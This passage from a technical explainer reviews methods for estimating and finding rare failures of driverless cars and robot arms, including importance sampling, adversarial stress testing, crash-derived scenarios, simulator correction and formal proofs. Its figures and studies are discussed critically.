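*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result, in which the missed region can also be the more likely one. For example, if the second kind of failure began at −4.5, it would make up 92% of the risk, and the same 570 runs would miss all of it.

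A tester who knows about both regions can fix this by drawing half the runs around 5 and half around −5, which again gives a 10% standard error after about 570 runs in total. But the conditions for a driverless car may have hundreds of dimensions, and nobody has a list of all the regions where it fails.

Adaptive methods search for those regions automatically, but they can miss some too. In a two-dimensional test problem, Arief and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which runs a batch of simulations, shifts the sampling distribution towards the most dangerous ones and repeats. With only one cluster of conditions, the method settled on one region and underestimated the failure probability by about 50%, even though the reported relative error was mostly below 5%. It did well with two clusters.

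### Splitting a rare event into stages

Another approach breaks the rare event into a chain of more likely ones. Before a car hits the one in front, the gap has to fall below ten metres, then five, then two. The probability of a crash is the probability of reaching the first stage, times the probability of reaching the second from the first, and so on:

$$P = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\cdots P(A_K \mid A_{K-1}).$$

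The tester runs ordinary simulations until some reach the first stage, discards the rest, and starts new runs from variations of those that reached it. With six stages, each passed by one run in ten, the final event has a probability of one in a million. If the runs were independent, estimating this probability with a 10% relative standard error would take 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,400 in total, compared with 100 million for plain simulation.

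The runs aren't independent, because each stage starts from variations of a few survivors. If all the survivors involve a braking car, later stages may never include a cyclist. Splitting underestimated the failure probability by 30 to 40% in the test problem of Arief and colleagues.

Splitting also needs a measure of how close each run came to the failures that matter. Like extrapolation from near-crashes, splitting fails when a car doesn't detect a pedestrian at all, because the tester has no intermediate stages to select.

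### Early tests on driving software

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applies the cross-entropy method to a complete learned driving system. The simulator reproduced about two kilometres of a Californian motorway, with five other vehicles controlled by models trained on recordings of real traffic. The search covered the vehicles' starting positions, angles and speeds, plus 404 numbers that determined how the other drivers behaved. It moved towards scenarios that boxed in the car under test and raised the speed of the vehicles behind it by about 20%.

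The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation with the same number of runs, not counting the runs spent learning where to look for them. For one of the two driving policies, learning took 500,000 runs and the estimate took 100,000. By the formula for plain simulation, 600,000 plain simulation runs would have given a more precise estimate. For the other policy, which drove from camera images, learning took only 20,000 runs, so counting them reduces the saving less.

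*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) introduced a smoother form of splitting. The method gradually gives more weight to dangerous conditions, rather than discarding every run that misses a threshold. It also moves runs towards failure using gradients, which show how a small change in the conditions would affect safety. A neural network reshapes the space of conditions so that successive stages overlap more, which makes the probability of passing from one to the next easier to estimate.

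The table gives the typical error of each method as a share of the true failure rate, over ten trials. All three methods had the same budget of 50,000 to 100,000 simulator calls, including those made in the learning stage.

| System | Failures per million runs | Plain simulation | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rocket landing in gusty wind | 23 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
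| Small car climbing a hill | 16 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Racing program AttentionAgentRacer | About 25 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing program WorldModelRacer | About 9.5 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

The errors for the racing programs measure only random variation between trials, because even two million plain runs weren't enough to establish the true failure rates firmly. Neural bridge sampling was the most accurate method in every row, but an error of 35% or 48% is still large. For the hill-climbing car, splitting did worse than plain simulation because the failures lay in a thin, irregular region that was hard to explore.

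In theory, the method's advantage over plain simulation grows as failures become rarer, roughly as $1/(P \ln^2 P)$, where $P$ is the probability of failure. The advantage is about 44 times greater for a one-in-a-million failure than for a one-in-ten-thousand failure.

### Estimates that err on the safe side

Arief and colleagues' method, Deep-PrAE, deals with missed failure regions by aiming for an upper bound on the failure rate, so that any mistakes make the machine look more dangerous than it is. It first trains a neural network to separate failures from safe runs, then enlarges the predicted failure region until it includes everything that the test runs haven't shown to be safe. It then finds the most likely failure in each part of the enlarged region and samples around each one.

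The guarantee depends on a property called orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if one set of conditions causes a failure, any set at least as extreme in every respect does too. A safe run therefore shows that any set of conditions milder in every respect is also safe.

They tested Deep-PrAE on one car following another for a minute, with 15 random changes to the leading car's throttle. Harder braking by the leading car usually makes a crash more likely, so the condition roughly holds. They estimated that Deep-PrAE would need 1,000 runs, taking about 400 seconds, to check whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million, while plain simulation would take months.

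The following car used a fixed formula to control its speed, not a learned policy. The condition is much harder to defend for learned perception. A detector might miss a pedestrian at 20 metres but find the same one at 15 and 25, so a safe run at one distance wouldn't show that a greater distance was safe.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Short scenes with few vehicles are easier to sample than whole drives. In a long drive, other road users make thousands of decisions, and the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for all of them. Suppose a tester slightly changes the probabilities of 1,000 decisions, so that each ratio varies by about 10% around its average of one. The average squared weight is then $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, so 21,000 weighted runs carry roughly as much information as one run with equal weights. Liu and Feng say this growth is why most earlier tests based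 on importance sampling covered only short scenes with few moving objects.

A neural network could learn which decisions to change, but the "curse of rarity" affects learning as well as testing. Training adjusts the network according to how each run turned out. If only one moment in a million affects whether a crash happens, random variation from the other moments obscures the useful signal.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2023) offered a solution to both problems. The simulated cars normally drive as people do in recorded traffic, but at selected moments a neural network sets the probability that one car near the vehicle under test makes a dangerous manoeuvre. Each crash is then weighted by the ratio between how often human drivers would make the decisions that led to it and how often the simulated cars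 make them. If human drivers would make a certain lane change once in 10,000 opportunities and the simulated car makes it once in ten, a crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash. Decisions whose probabilities the network doesn't change have a ratio of one, so they add no variation to the weights.

To train the network, the researchers kept only the moments when a crash was possible in the near term and joined them together. In one training task, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which used all the data, made no progress on that task, while the dense version learned to cause crashes.

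The next table shows how many tests each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence. The counts exclude the runs used to train the traffic, but a trained environment can be reused. One environment still made testing about 1,000 times faster when applied to a second driving model without retraining.

| Test | Plain simulation | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
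| Two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,800 | 2,400 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

In the last two rows, a Lincoln with open-source driving software drove on a physical track while its computer received simulated traffic. The Lincoln could react to a simulated car cutting in, or crash into it, without danger.

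For the short highway drive, the researchers checked their method against 234 million plain simulations. At the reported crash rate, those runs contained only about 37 crashes, so the researchers could confirm the accelerated estimate to within about a third. The check was useful because another way of training the traffic had underestimated the crash rate. Repeating it with the real car would have meant driving the tracks more than 20 million times, which was not possible. The largest speed-ups are therefore the least certain, since 117 or 156 tests could miss a whole kind of crash.

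Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they match those from plain simulation in the same environment. Any error in that environment remains. The tests varied the roads and the surrounding vehicles but not, for example, the weather or temporary roadworks. *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023), from CCAT, a research centre that helped fund the study, describes one source of data for such simulations, a set of sensors at junctions in Ann Arbor and Detroit that record the movements of road users from cars to pedestrians. Data from two cities in Michigan may not represent how people drive elsewhere.

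### Sampling with hundreds of variables

More recently, researchers have tried to make importance sampling more efficient when there are many variables. A common choice for $q$ is a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, each with its own table of how the variables vary together. With 202 variables, each table has about 20,500 distinct entries, too many to estimate reliably from a few thousand runs.

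*Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) assumes that each cluster varies mainly along a few directions. With eight directions, about 1,600 numbers describe the pattern. One test simulated a diving F-16 whose automatic system had to pull up despite drifting sensors. The jet could fail by hitting the ground or stalling. In each of the five test problems, a version of the new method gave the most accurate estimate of the failure rate.

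Those problems had at most four known types of failure, and the method used eight clusters. A driverless car could have far more types of failure. When Arief and colleagues tested a problem with failures in every direction, even a mixture of 75 clusters gave an estimate that was too low, though the reported error was small. Better clusters make a search more efficient, but they don't show that it has found every type of failure.

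### Why rare failures magnify a simulator's errors

Even a perfect sampling method estimates the failure rate in the simulator, not in the real world. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are most useful when the traffic model is accurate, and Sinha and colleagues assume that it is.

A small error in the model can greatly distort the estimated probability of a rare event. Suppose that in the toy case the real standard deviation is 1.1, while the simulator uses 1. The chance that $x$ exceeds 1 is then 16% in the simulator and 18% in reality, a difference that a comparison with ordinary data would probably miss. But the chance that $x$ exceeds 5 is 2.9 in ten million in the simulator and 27 in ten million in reality, so the simulator underestimates it almost tenfold. Liu and Feng similarly point out that, in models of other drivers, the behaviour that causes crashes may have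 a probability of around one in a million, so even a tiny absolute error is large relative to it.

Robot simulators have the added problem of physical contact. Whether a cup slips depends on friction, grip force and the exact shape of the handle, all of which are hard to measure and model.

Simulation errors can also make a policy look worse than it is. On two tasks in the Toyota study, policies succeeded more often on hardware than in simulation. On one of these, the mug-turning task, the simulator's time limit explained most of the gap, so such gaps can come from the test procedure as well as from the physics.

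### Correcting simulation with a few real rollouts

If a simulator's errors are consistent, testers can measure and subtract them. They run many simulations, then repeat a few of the same scenes on hardware. SureSim, the method in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, does this with a statistical technique called prediction-powered inference. Let $f$ be the simulated result for a scene and $y$ the real one, each 1 for success and 0 for failure. With $N$ simulated scenes and $n$ paired ones, the basic estimate of the real success rate is

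$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i).$$

The first term is the simulated success rate, and the second is the average error in the paired scenes. Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 10,000 simulations. In 100 other scenes, run both ways, the results are:

| | Simulated success | Simulated failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real success | 57 | 3 |
| Real failure | 15 | 25 |

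The real robot succeeds in 60 scenes and the simulated one in 72, so the correction is −12 percentage points and the estimate is 58%. Its variance is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(y-f)}{n} = \frac{0.21}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.166}{100},$$

which gives a 95% margin of about 8 points. The hardware results alone would give 60%, with a margin of 9.6 points. Matching the smaller margin without simulation would take about 143 hardware rollouts, so the simulator saves 43 of them.

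Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the second term, so running a million simulations would barely help. Precision depends mainly on how often the simulator and the robot give the same result on the same scene. If their results differed in 30 scenes out of 100 instead of 18, with the same average error, the estimate would be less precise than one from the hardware results alone. Testers can avoid this by giving the simulations less weight. In tests with two kinds of robot policy, SureSim needed 20 to 25% fewer hardware rollouts for a given level of certainty, a reduction similar to the one in the example.

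Simulation saves few real rollouts when harm is rare. The real harm rate can't exceed the simulated rate plus the rate of harms that the simulator misses. Suppose the simulated rate is 0.1% and the simulator misses no harms in 100 paired rollouts. By the rule of three, it could still miss harms in up to 3% of rollouts, so the upper bound on the real harm rate is about 3.1%. Lowering the limit on missed harms to 0.1% would take about 3,000 paired rollouts, as many as it would take to show a harm rate that low without a simulator.

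Missed harms are a more dangerous simulator error than false alarms, and they occur in scenes that look safe in the simulator. Testers would therefore not find them by repeating only the scenes in which the simulator predicts harm, using a dummy in place of a person. Those repeats would reveal false alarms, with fewer tests than repeating every scene.

### Video models as simulators

Building a conventional simulator requires specifying the shape, weight and friction of every object. A video model can replace such a simulator by learning from recordings to predict what the cameras will see next. The policy receives an image and chooses a movement, the model generates the images that would follow, and the cycle repeats. To test a new object or background, the tester only has to edit the first image.

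In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team did this with Veo, the company's video generator. It compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot, covering eight versions of its policies and five tasks. The generated videos predicted which versions would do better, in familiar scenes and in scenes with new objects or backgrounds. They also predicted which kinds of change would reduce performance most.

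The team also used Veo to look for scenes in which a policy behaved dangerously. Some hazards are physical, such as a hand in the robot's path. Others depend on what objects are for, as when someone asks the robot to put a plastic bowl on a hot stove. A video model suits these tests because nobody has to put a hand near a real robot. The tests show that a policy *can* behave unsafely in a generated scene, but they don't estimate how often it would do so in real use.

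Injury also depends on things a video doesn't show. A light touch and a hard push could produce the same images, and a cracked glass may look intact. Recordings of robots probably contain few accidents too, so a model trained on them has little to learn from. If a generated video shows the gripper stopping just short of someone's fingers, the reason could be the policy's behaviour or the model's lack of examples. The 1,600 real rollouts are too few to tell which, at about 200 per policy version. A version that caused no harm in any of its rollouts could still have a harm rate as high as 1.5%.

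### Why agreement on rankings is not enough

Suppose three policies succeed in 40, 60 and 80% of real rollouts, and in 20, 30 and 40% of simulated ones. The two sets of results are perfectly correlated, so a developer could safely use the simulator to choose the best policy. But the simulated success rates are half the real ones, so using them as direct estimates of real performance would be wrong by a factor of two.

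A simulator that predicts success well may still predict harm poorly. In ManiGuard, simulation predicted the physical arm's rate of safe success well but its rate of violations hardly at all. Part of that difference may be due to chance, because violations are less common and harder to measure. But a simulator may also be able to predict whether a jar reaches the shelf without being able to predict whether the arm brushes a glass on the way.

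Sinha and colleagues tested two racing programs with nearly identical average scores, 903 and 899, but one failed catastrophically about 2.6 times as often as the other. Average performance is therefore a poor substitute for failure rate when checking a simulator. A developer who had compared only average scores would have no evidence that the simulator could detect this difference.

Checking a rare harm rate directly takes a lot of real data. To confirm a simulated rate of one in 1,000 to within about 50%, testers would need around 15 harmful events, and so about 15,000 hardware rollouts. Large driverless fleets already have enough data for common harms. Waymo's 183 injury crashes by June 2026 would be enough to check a simulated injury rate to within about 15%, provided the simulations used the same software versions, streets and traffic. But Waymo's fleet has had only three serious crashes,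 so testers could detect only a very large error in a simulated rate of serious injury.

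## Deliberate searches for failure

A tester who doesn't need to estimate a crash rate can steer every simulated run towards a crash, however unlikely that crash is. Developers find these searches useful because they can replay a crash and try to fix the fault that caused it.

The number of failures a search finds is a poor measure of danger. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that generated 330 driving scenarios, 52 of which ended in a crash. Only four of those crashes were distinct. The others varied details that had no bearing on how the tested car should drive.

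### Adaptive stress testing

Anyone can crash a simulated car by dropping a wall in front of it. Adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for failures that could plausibly happen. It uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary, an algorithm that controls part of the surroundings or the errors in the vehicle's sensor readings. With sensor errors, each run goes as follows:

1. The simulator sets up a scene, such as a car about to cut in front of a truck.
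2. At every time step, the adversary shifts the position at which the truck perceives the car.
3. The truck's software, whose workings the adversary can't see, reacts to the false position.
4. The adversary receives a score and adjusts its behaviour to score higher in later runs.

The score for a run is

$$\sum_t \log p(a_t) \;-\; \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the vehicles collide,}\\ \alpha + c\,d_{\min} & \text{if they don't.}\end{cases}$$

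Here $a_t$ is the error at step $t$, $p(a_t)$ is its probability density under an assumed model of sensor noise, and $d_{\min}$ is the shortest distance between the vehicles during the run. The constants $\alpha$ and $c$ set the penalty for a run without a collision. This penalty is smaller when the vehicles come closer to each other, so the adversary can learn which errors bring them together before it has caused a crash.

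The first term favours likely errors. With bell-shaped noise, one error of three standard deviations lowers the score by 4.5 points, as much as nine errors of one standard deviation each. The adversary therefore often does better with a run of small errors in the same direction than with one large error.

### Two searches on commercial truck software

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) compares AST with diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) on the planning software of a commercial driverless truck. In DiFS, a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, produces sequences of sensor errors. DiFS runs them in the simulator, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains the model on those and repeats.

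In the test scene, a car cuts in front of the truck on a highway. Each search had 1,000 training runs before the runs in the table.

| Method | Runs | Share with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sensor errors | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

None of these percentages is a crash rate for the truck. The random runs come closest to measuring one, and by the rule of three they give an upper bound of 0.15% on the collision rate for this one scene and noise model. They also show that the software was fairly robust, since a simple textbook driving model crashed in 40% of its runs under the same noise.

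AST found far more collisions than DiFS, but DiFS's nine are probably more useful because they involved sensor errors about as likely as those in the random runs. AST's collisions needed much less likely errors and tended to follow a single pattern. Four of DiFS's nine were physically unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner, but give no such breakdown for AST.

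They also condensed 300 of AST's collisions into three typical error patterns. Replaying these patterns caused a collision in every scene they tried, so engineers can investigate three patterns instead of 300 separate collisions.

The study covered one manoeuvre, and nobody has checked whether a real truck would fail in the same way. The noise model was based on an assumption about the worst errors a sensor specification would allow, not on measurements. Torc Robotics, which develops driverless trucks, funded the work, and three of its employees were co-authors.

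The scoring also treats the error at each time step as independent of the last. Under that assumption, 20 leftward errors in a row have about a one-in-a-million chance, but a misaligned sensor would produce them every time. A failure that the search ranks as very unlikely could therefore be fairly common on a damaged truck.

### Scenarios from crash records

Testers can also start from situations known to be dangerous. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) used records and videos of 143 crashes between cars in China. Rear-end crashes were the most common type, so Zhou described them with four numbers: the speeds of the two cars, the gap between them and how hard the front car braked. Combining values of these numbers gave 60,480 test cases for Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's driving software.

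This test counted a case as safety-critical if the cars came within two seconds of colliding, but it set no pass mark. The search changed one case at a time and usually kept the more dangerous version, but sometimes kept a safer one to avoid getting stuck near one kind of crash. It found 84% of the safety-critical cases and 97% of those that ended in a crash.

That coverage applies only to rear-end conflicts on a straight, dry road in daylight. Zhou also removed extreme values from the crash data, so the front car's average deceleration never exceeds about 1.85 metres per second squared. An emergency stop can be four times as hard. Crash records are also limited because they show where people fail, and software may fail in other situations.

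### A driving test in two parts

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an outside body should test driverless cars before large-scale use. The first part of the proposed test, the Driver Licensing Test, has 14 scenarios that together represent 71.5% of crash types in city driving. Each scenario contains dozens of cases, graded by how hard the car must brake compared with human drivers in similar events. Testers leave out cases that need almost no reaction and those that require harder braking than any human driver in the data managed.

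The car attempts each case three times, and a single collision fails the whole test. Autoware, an open-source driving system, passed 6 of the 14 scenarios in simulation. The table shows some of the results.

| Situation | Cases | Passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 50 | 50 |
| Pedestrian crosses elsewhere | 33 | 7 |
| Autoware enters a roundabout | 40 | 40 |
| Another vehicle enters the roundabout | 74 | 19 |
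| Oncoming vehicle drifts into Autoware's lane | 51 | 0 |

The two pedestrian rows show why an overall score would be a poor guide to what needs fixing. Autoware could stop for people, but it didn't seem to account for them away from crosswalks. In one case the car braked late and too gently, even though the pedestrian was nearly 15 metres away.

Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla running the company's Full Self-Driving software on a physical track, using a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms that a vehicle can drive over. The Tesla passed all ten cases, drawn from two scenarios. This result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% in such cases. The researchers intended only to show that the method works with real vehicles.

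In the second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, the car drives laps through simulated traffic that is more dangerous than normal, rather than working through a fixed list of cases. Importance sampling converts the crashes into an estimated rate for normal traffic, so the test measures risk as well as finding failures. It doesn't set a pass mark, but the natural comparison is with human drivers. Autoware had about three crashes per thousand miles, compared with about three per million for human drivers in Michigan. The laps also exposed a fault that made Autoware freeze in a small roundabout when another vehicle was in a particular position. Its developers then fixed the fault.

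The thousandfold difference is too large for modest simulator errors to explain, but the exact rate is less reliable. Simulated human drivers crash about as often as real ones, but this isn't an independent check on the simulator because the researchers adjusted the simulated drivers' lapses of attention to match Michigan's crash records. The researchers also gave Autoware the true positions of other road users, so neither part of the test included its perception software.

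### Waymo's attentive model driver

Waymo compares its cars with a model of a driver who is sober and already looking at the danger. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) calls this model NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". In each scenario, another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light, and the car has to brake or swerve. The scenarios come from human crashes and near-crashes, Waymo's own test drives and experts' knowledge of the system. Most tests run in simulation with recorded or simulated sensor data, so they include perception. Waymo checks the simulated results with track tests.

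To pass, the car must roughly match or beat the model in each group of scenarios, on both collisions and the risk of serious injury. Waymo groups scenarios by type of conflict and by the other road user involved, so good results with cars can't hide poor results with cyclists. The car doesn't have to beat the model in every variation, which would be unreasonable because the model's result is the best of braking, swerving left and swerving right, whereas a person has to choose one.

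The model is a demanding benchmark. In reconstructions of fatal crashes that another road user had started, it reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo used the test as one of several checks before it started driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco. The scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur, so the results don't give a crash rate.

As in the Santa Monica crash, the comparison with a model driver covers how the car reacts but not how cautiously it was driving beforehand. The Driving Intelligence Test also covers some of that caution, because the car drives whole laps and chooses its own speed and position.

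### Making a robot arm do harm

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, search for household scenes in which robots that follow written instructions behave dangerously. They leave the instruction unchanged and add one object, such as a knife, that a careful robot could avoid while still doing its task. They first watch the arm perform the task normally and note where it moves, grasps or shakes. They put the object in one of those places and run the policy again. If the arm misses it, they find the point $\mathbf{x}^*$ where the gripper came closest, or where it closed, and move the object towards that point:

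$$\mathbf{p}_{k+1} = \mathbf{p}_k + \alpha\,\frac{\mathbf{x}^*-\mathbf{p}_k}{\lVert\mathbf{x}^*-\mathbf{p}_k\rVert}.$$

Here $\mathbf{p}_k$ is the object's position after $k$ moves and $\alpha$ is one centimetre. The search stops when the arm performs the targeted harmful action, such as picking up the knife or hitting an object repeatedly.

RedVLA measures physical behaviour, mostly in simulation. Within ten moves, it produced unsafe behaviour in 64.9% of episodes for the least affected of six models and 95.5% for the most affected, π0.5. These figures measure how well the search works, not how often the robots are unsafe. When Zhang and colleagues replayed scenes that had produced unsafe behaviour on the same model, single attempts produced it again 46 to 71% of the time. In the ManiGuard benchmark, where nobody moved objects into the arm's path to provoke failures, π0.5 broke a safety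 rule in 17.5% of rollouts. The tasks and rules differ, but the gap gives some idea of how much a search can raise the measured rate of unsafe behaviour.

RedVLA provoked unsafe behavior more often in models that were better at ordinary tasks. As in ManiGuard, a policy that acts less has fewer chances to do harm. The original OpenVLA completed 76.5% of ordinary tasks and behaved unsafely in 64.9% of RedVLA episodes, while another version completed 97% and behaved unsafely in 90.5%.

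The team repeated a few scenes on a physical arm, with a knife on the target object or cups in the way. The arm behaved unsafely in more than 80% of trials, with ten trials per task. This is good evidence that the problem also occurs outside the simulator, though some of the scenes, such as a knife lying on a pear, would be unusual in a kitchen. The study covered only damage and the misuse of dangerous objects, not injuries to people.

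### Tests of what a model knows about danger

The ASIMOV tests measure only answers. The first version, from *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), checked whether models understood physical danger and whether written rules for robots improved their judgement. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, present a harder version with three parts:

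- **Text:** 319 scenarios based on hospital injury reports. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from a grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the model has to choose the most likely injury from a list.
- **Video:** 287 generated clips of accidents. Among other questions, the model has to give the last moment at which someone could have prevented the injury.
- **Images:** 164 scenes with a stated limit, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg". The model has to point to objects the robot can handle safely.

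Three leading models of September 2025 named the right injury in 92.3% of the text scenarios on average. They did worse at judging what an action would do, with a best score of about 74%. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40 percentage points lower for video than for text. With the images, the models tested broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Newer models may well do better, but the pattern suggests that knowing a danger from a description is easier than spotting it in a scene.

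A robot could answer every question correctly and still knock over a glass, because the network that controls its arm may not use that knowledge. A wrong answer is more informative, since a robot that relies on the model to choose its actions would probably make the same mistake. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on its robot models, uses the newer ASIMOV tests and describes plans for automated searches for failures, which could help to find unsafe behavior that the questions miss.

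People may also attack robots, for example by tampering with their sensor inputs or instructions. Security testers look for vulnerabilities to these attacks separately.

### When a driving test is valid

Critics often object that failure searches produce crashes no driver could avoid. Li and colleagues call this false rejection and cite strong evidence of it. A manual review of 192 crashes generated by one tool found that other vehicles were responsible for 151. Other vehicles were also responsible for all 1,109 crashes generated by another method.

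The opposite error, false acceptance, occurs when a car passes a test that didn't require it to do anything. Suppose two cars approach a merge at the same speed and will collide only if their distances from the merge point differ by 10 metres or less. A car that never checks for other cars would pass most randomly generated tests of this kind.

Li and colleagues therefore set two conditions for a valid test. A car that doesn't change its speed must fail, and the car must have at least one safe option within its normal braking and acceleration. For example, if a car needs four seconds to reach the merge and traffic on the main road travels at 15 metres per second, the car can safely go first only if the next vehicle is at least 60 metres from the merge. The hardest valid test of going first places that vehicle just over 60 metres away. If the vehicle is closer, the car has to wait, so the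 test is valid only if the car has room to stop.

Li and colleagues found that a driving system can pass a hard test and still crash in an easier one, so engineers can't run only the hardest fair test and assume that the car can handle the rest. Of the eight openly available systems they tested, five sometimes failed in this way, including all four that used one network for most of the driving. This happened in 1.7 to 7.3% of cases in the affected scenarios. One of the four, LMDrive, merged ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point but waited when a second car followed 10 metres behind the first, though the second car should have made no difference.

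These were open systems in simulators, and commercial software may be more consistent. But testers can't assume that, so it makes sense to test easy and moderate cases too, as the Driver Licensing Test does.

Researchers disagree about whether a car should fail a test when it crashes because someone else broke the rules. Li and colleagues say that a car shouldn't fail because another vehicle ran a stop sign. Liu and colleagues describe a test in which Autoware had a green light and hit a simulated car that ran a red one, and they argue that Autoware should have been more cautious. Li and colleagues' approach makes sense for deciding who was to blame, but counting these crashes as failures is better for preventing injuries, because real drivers do run red lights and a careful driver can avoid some of the resulting crashes.

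In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) count a crash against the car only if a "careful and competent" model driver would have avoided it. They trained their search to produce such crashes. On city streets, 88.7% of the crashes it produced met this standard, about twice the share for the best rival method. On roundabouts the share fell to 57.5%, partly because the model driver avoids crashes by braking in its lane, which helps less on a curve.

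Unavoidable crashes sometimes have little effect on test results. In *ReactBench-AD* (2026), which puts obstacles in a car's path, even hard braking couldn't prevent 22 to 28% of collisions when the obstacle was half a second ahead. Leaving those cases out changed the measured effects by at most 0.2 percentage points. Excluding such crashes can hide a car's lack of caution before they became unavoidable.

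### Training for the test, and the risk that remains

Once a test is public, developers can train for it. Jindal and colleagues trained models on data generated in the same way as ASIMOV's, and those models beat all the leading ones on ASIMOV's questions. They may have learned something general about safety or just how to answer that kind of question.

Zhang and colleagues used the failures that RedVLA found to train a monitor that stops the robot arm. On familiar tasks, the monitor cut unsafe behaviour from 91% to 31% of episodes. Much of the improvement carried over to tasks left out of its training, where the rate fell from 98% to 47%.

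Liu and colleagues respond to this problem by randomising the traffic in the Driving Intelligence Test, so that no two laps are the same. Developers can't memorise cases, but they can still learn how the simulated drivers behave, because the traffic simulator is open source and anyone can practise in it. An outside tester could make this harder by keeping some scenarios and driver models secret and replacing them regularly.

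Even a genuine pass doesn't put an upper limit on the remaining risk in ordinary use, because the rule of three doesn't apply to conditions chosen by a search. If AST had caused no collisions in its 300 runs, the truck might have been safe, or the adversary might have been badly trained. When Warner and colleagues tuned AST, it caused collisions in only 3% of runs with two of the learning rates they tried, instead of 96%.

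A fixed list of cases can set an upper limit on a car's crash rate only in those cases. To pass the Driver Licensing Test, a car must complete each of 723 cases three times without a collision, or 2,169 attempts in total. If the attempts were independent, its average crash rate in those cases would be at most 0.14%. This limit is per attempt, not per mile, and it doesn't cover the 28.5% of crash types that the test's 14 scenarios leave out.

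## Mathematical proof and run-time monitoring

A mathematical proof can rule out a failure in every case, including cases nobody thought to test, whereas a search that finds no failures may have missed some. A proof of safety shows that, under stated assumptions, a system that starts in any permitted state never enters a forbidden one. For one car following another, a state might consist of both cars' positions and speeds, and the forbidden states are those in which the cars touch.

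Many such proofs work by induction. Engineers look for a set of states $S$ that includes every permitted starting state and no forbidden one. They then show that the system can't leave $S$ in a single step:

$$x \in S \;\Longrightarrow\; f(x,w) \in S \quad \text{for every } w \in W.$$

Here $f$ gives the next state, and $W$ contains everything the assumptions allow the surroundings to do, such as how hard the car in front may brake. A system that starts in $S$ is still in $S$ after one step, and therefore after every later step.

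This argument doesn't depend on how often each state occurs, so rare conditions are no harder to cover than common ones. The proof applies only where its assumptions hold, but within them it still applies after a distribution shift.

### Computing everything that could happen

Reachability analysis calculates every state a system could be in at a given time. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) uses it to keep a robot arm from hurting people nearby. Suppose a sensor locates someone's hand to within 1 cm, and the hand moves at no more than 2 metres per second. After a tenth of a second, the hand must be within 21 cm of its measured position. If the arm can stop in that time and moves at most 10 cm while stopping, a gap of more than 31 cm between the arm and the hand's measured position guarantees that the two won't touch before the arm stops.

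The exact set of reachable states usually has a complicated shape, so software encloses it in a simpler one, such as a box. The enclosure may include states that the machine could never reach, which can cause false alarms, but it can't leave out a reachable collision. Over longer periods, enclosures tend to grow until they include a collision whatever the machine does, so they can't be used to prove that any action is safe.

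### Proofs about neural networks

If a learned policy controls the machine, $f$ contains a neural network. In a common type of network, each node adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. For any fixed set of nodes that output zero, the network is linear and easy to analyse. But with 300 nodes, there are $2^{300}$ possible sets, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

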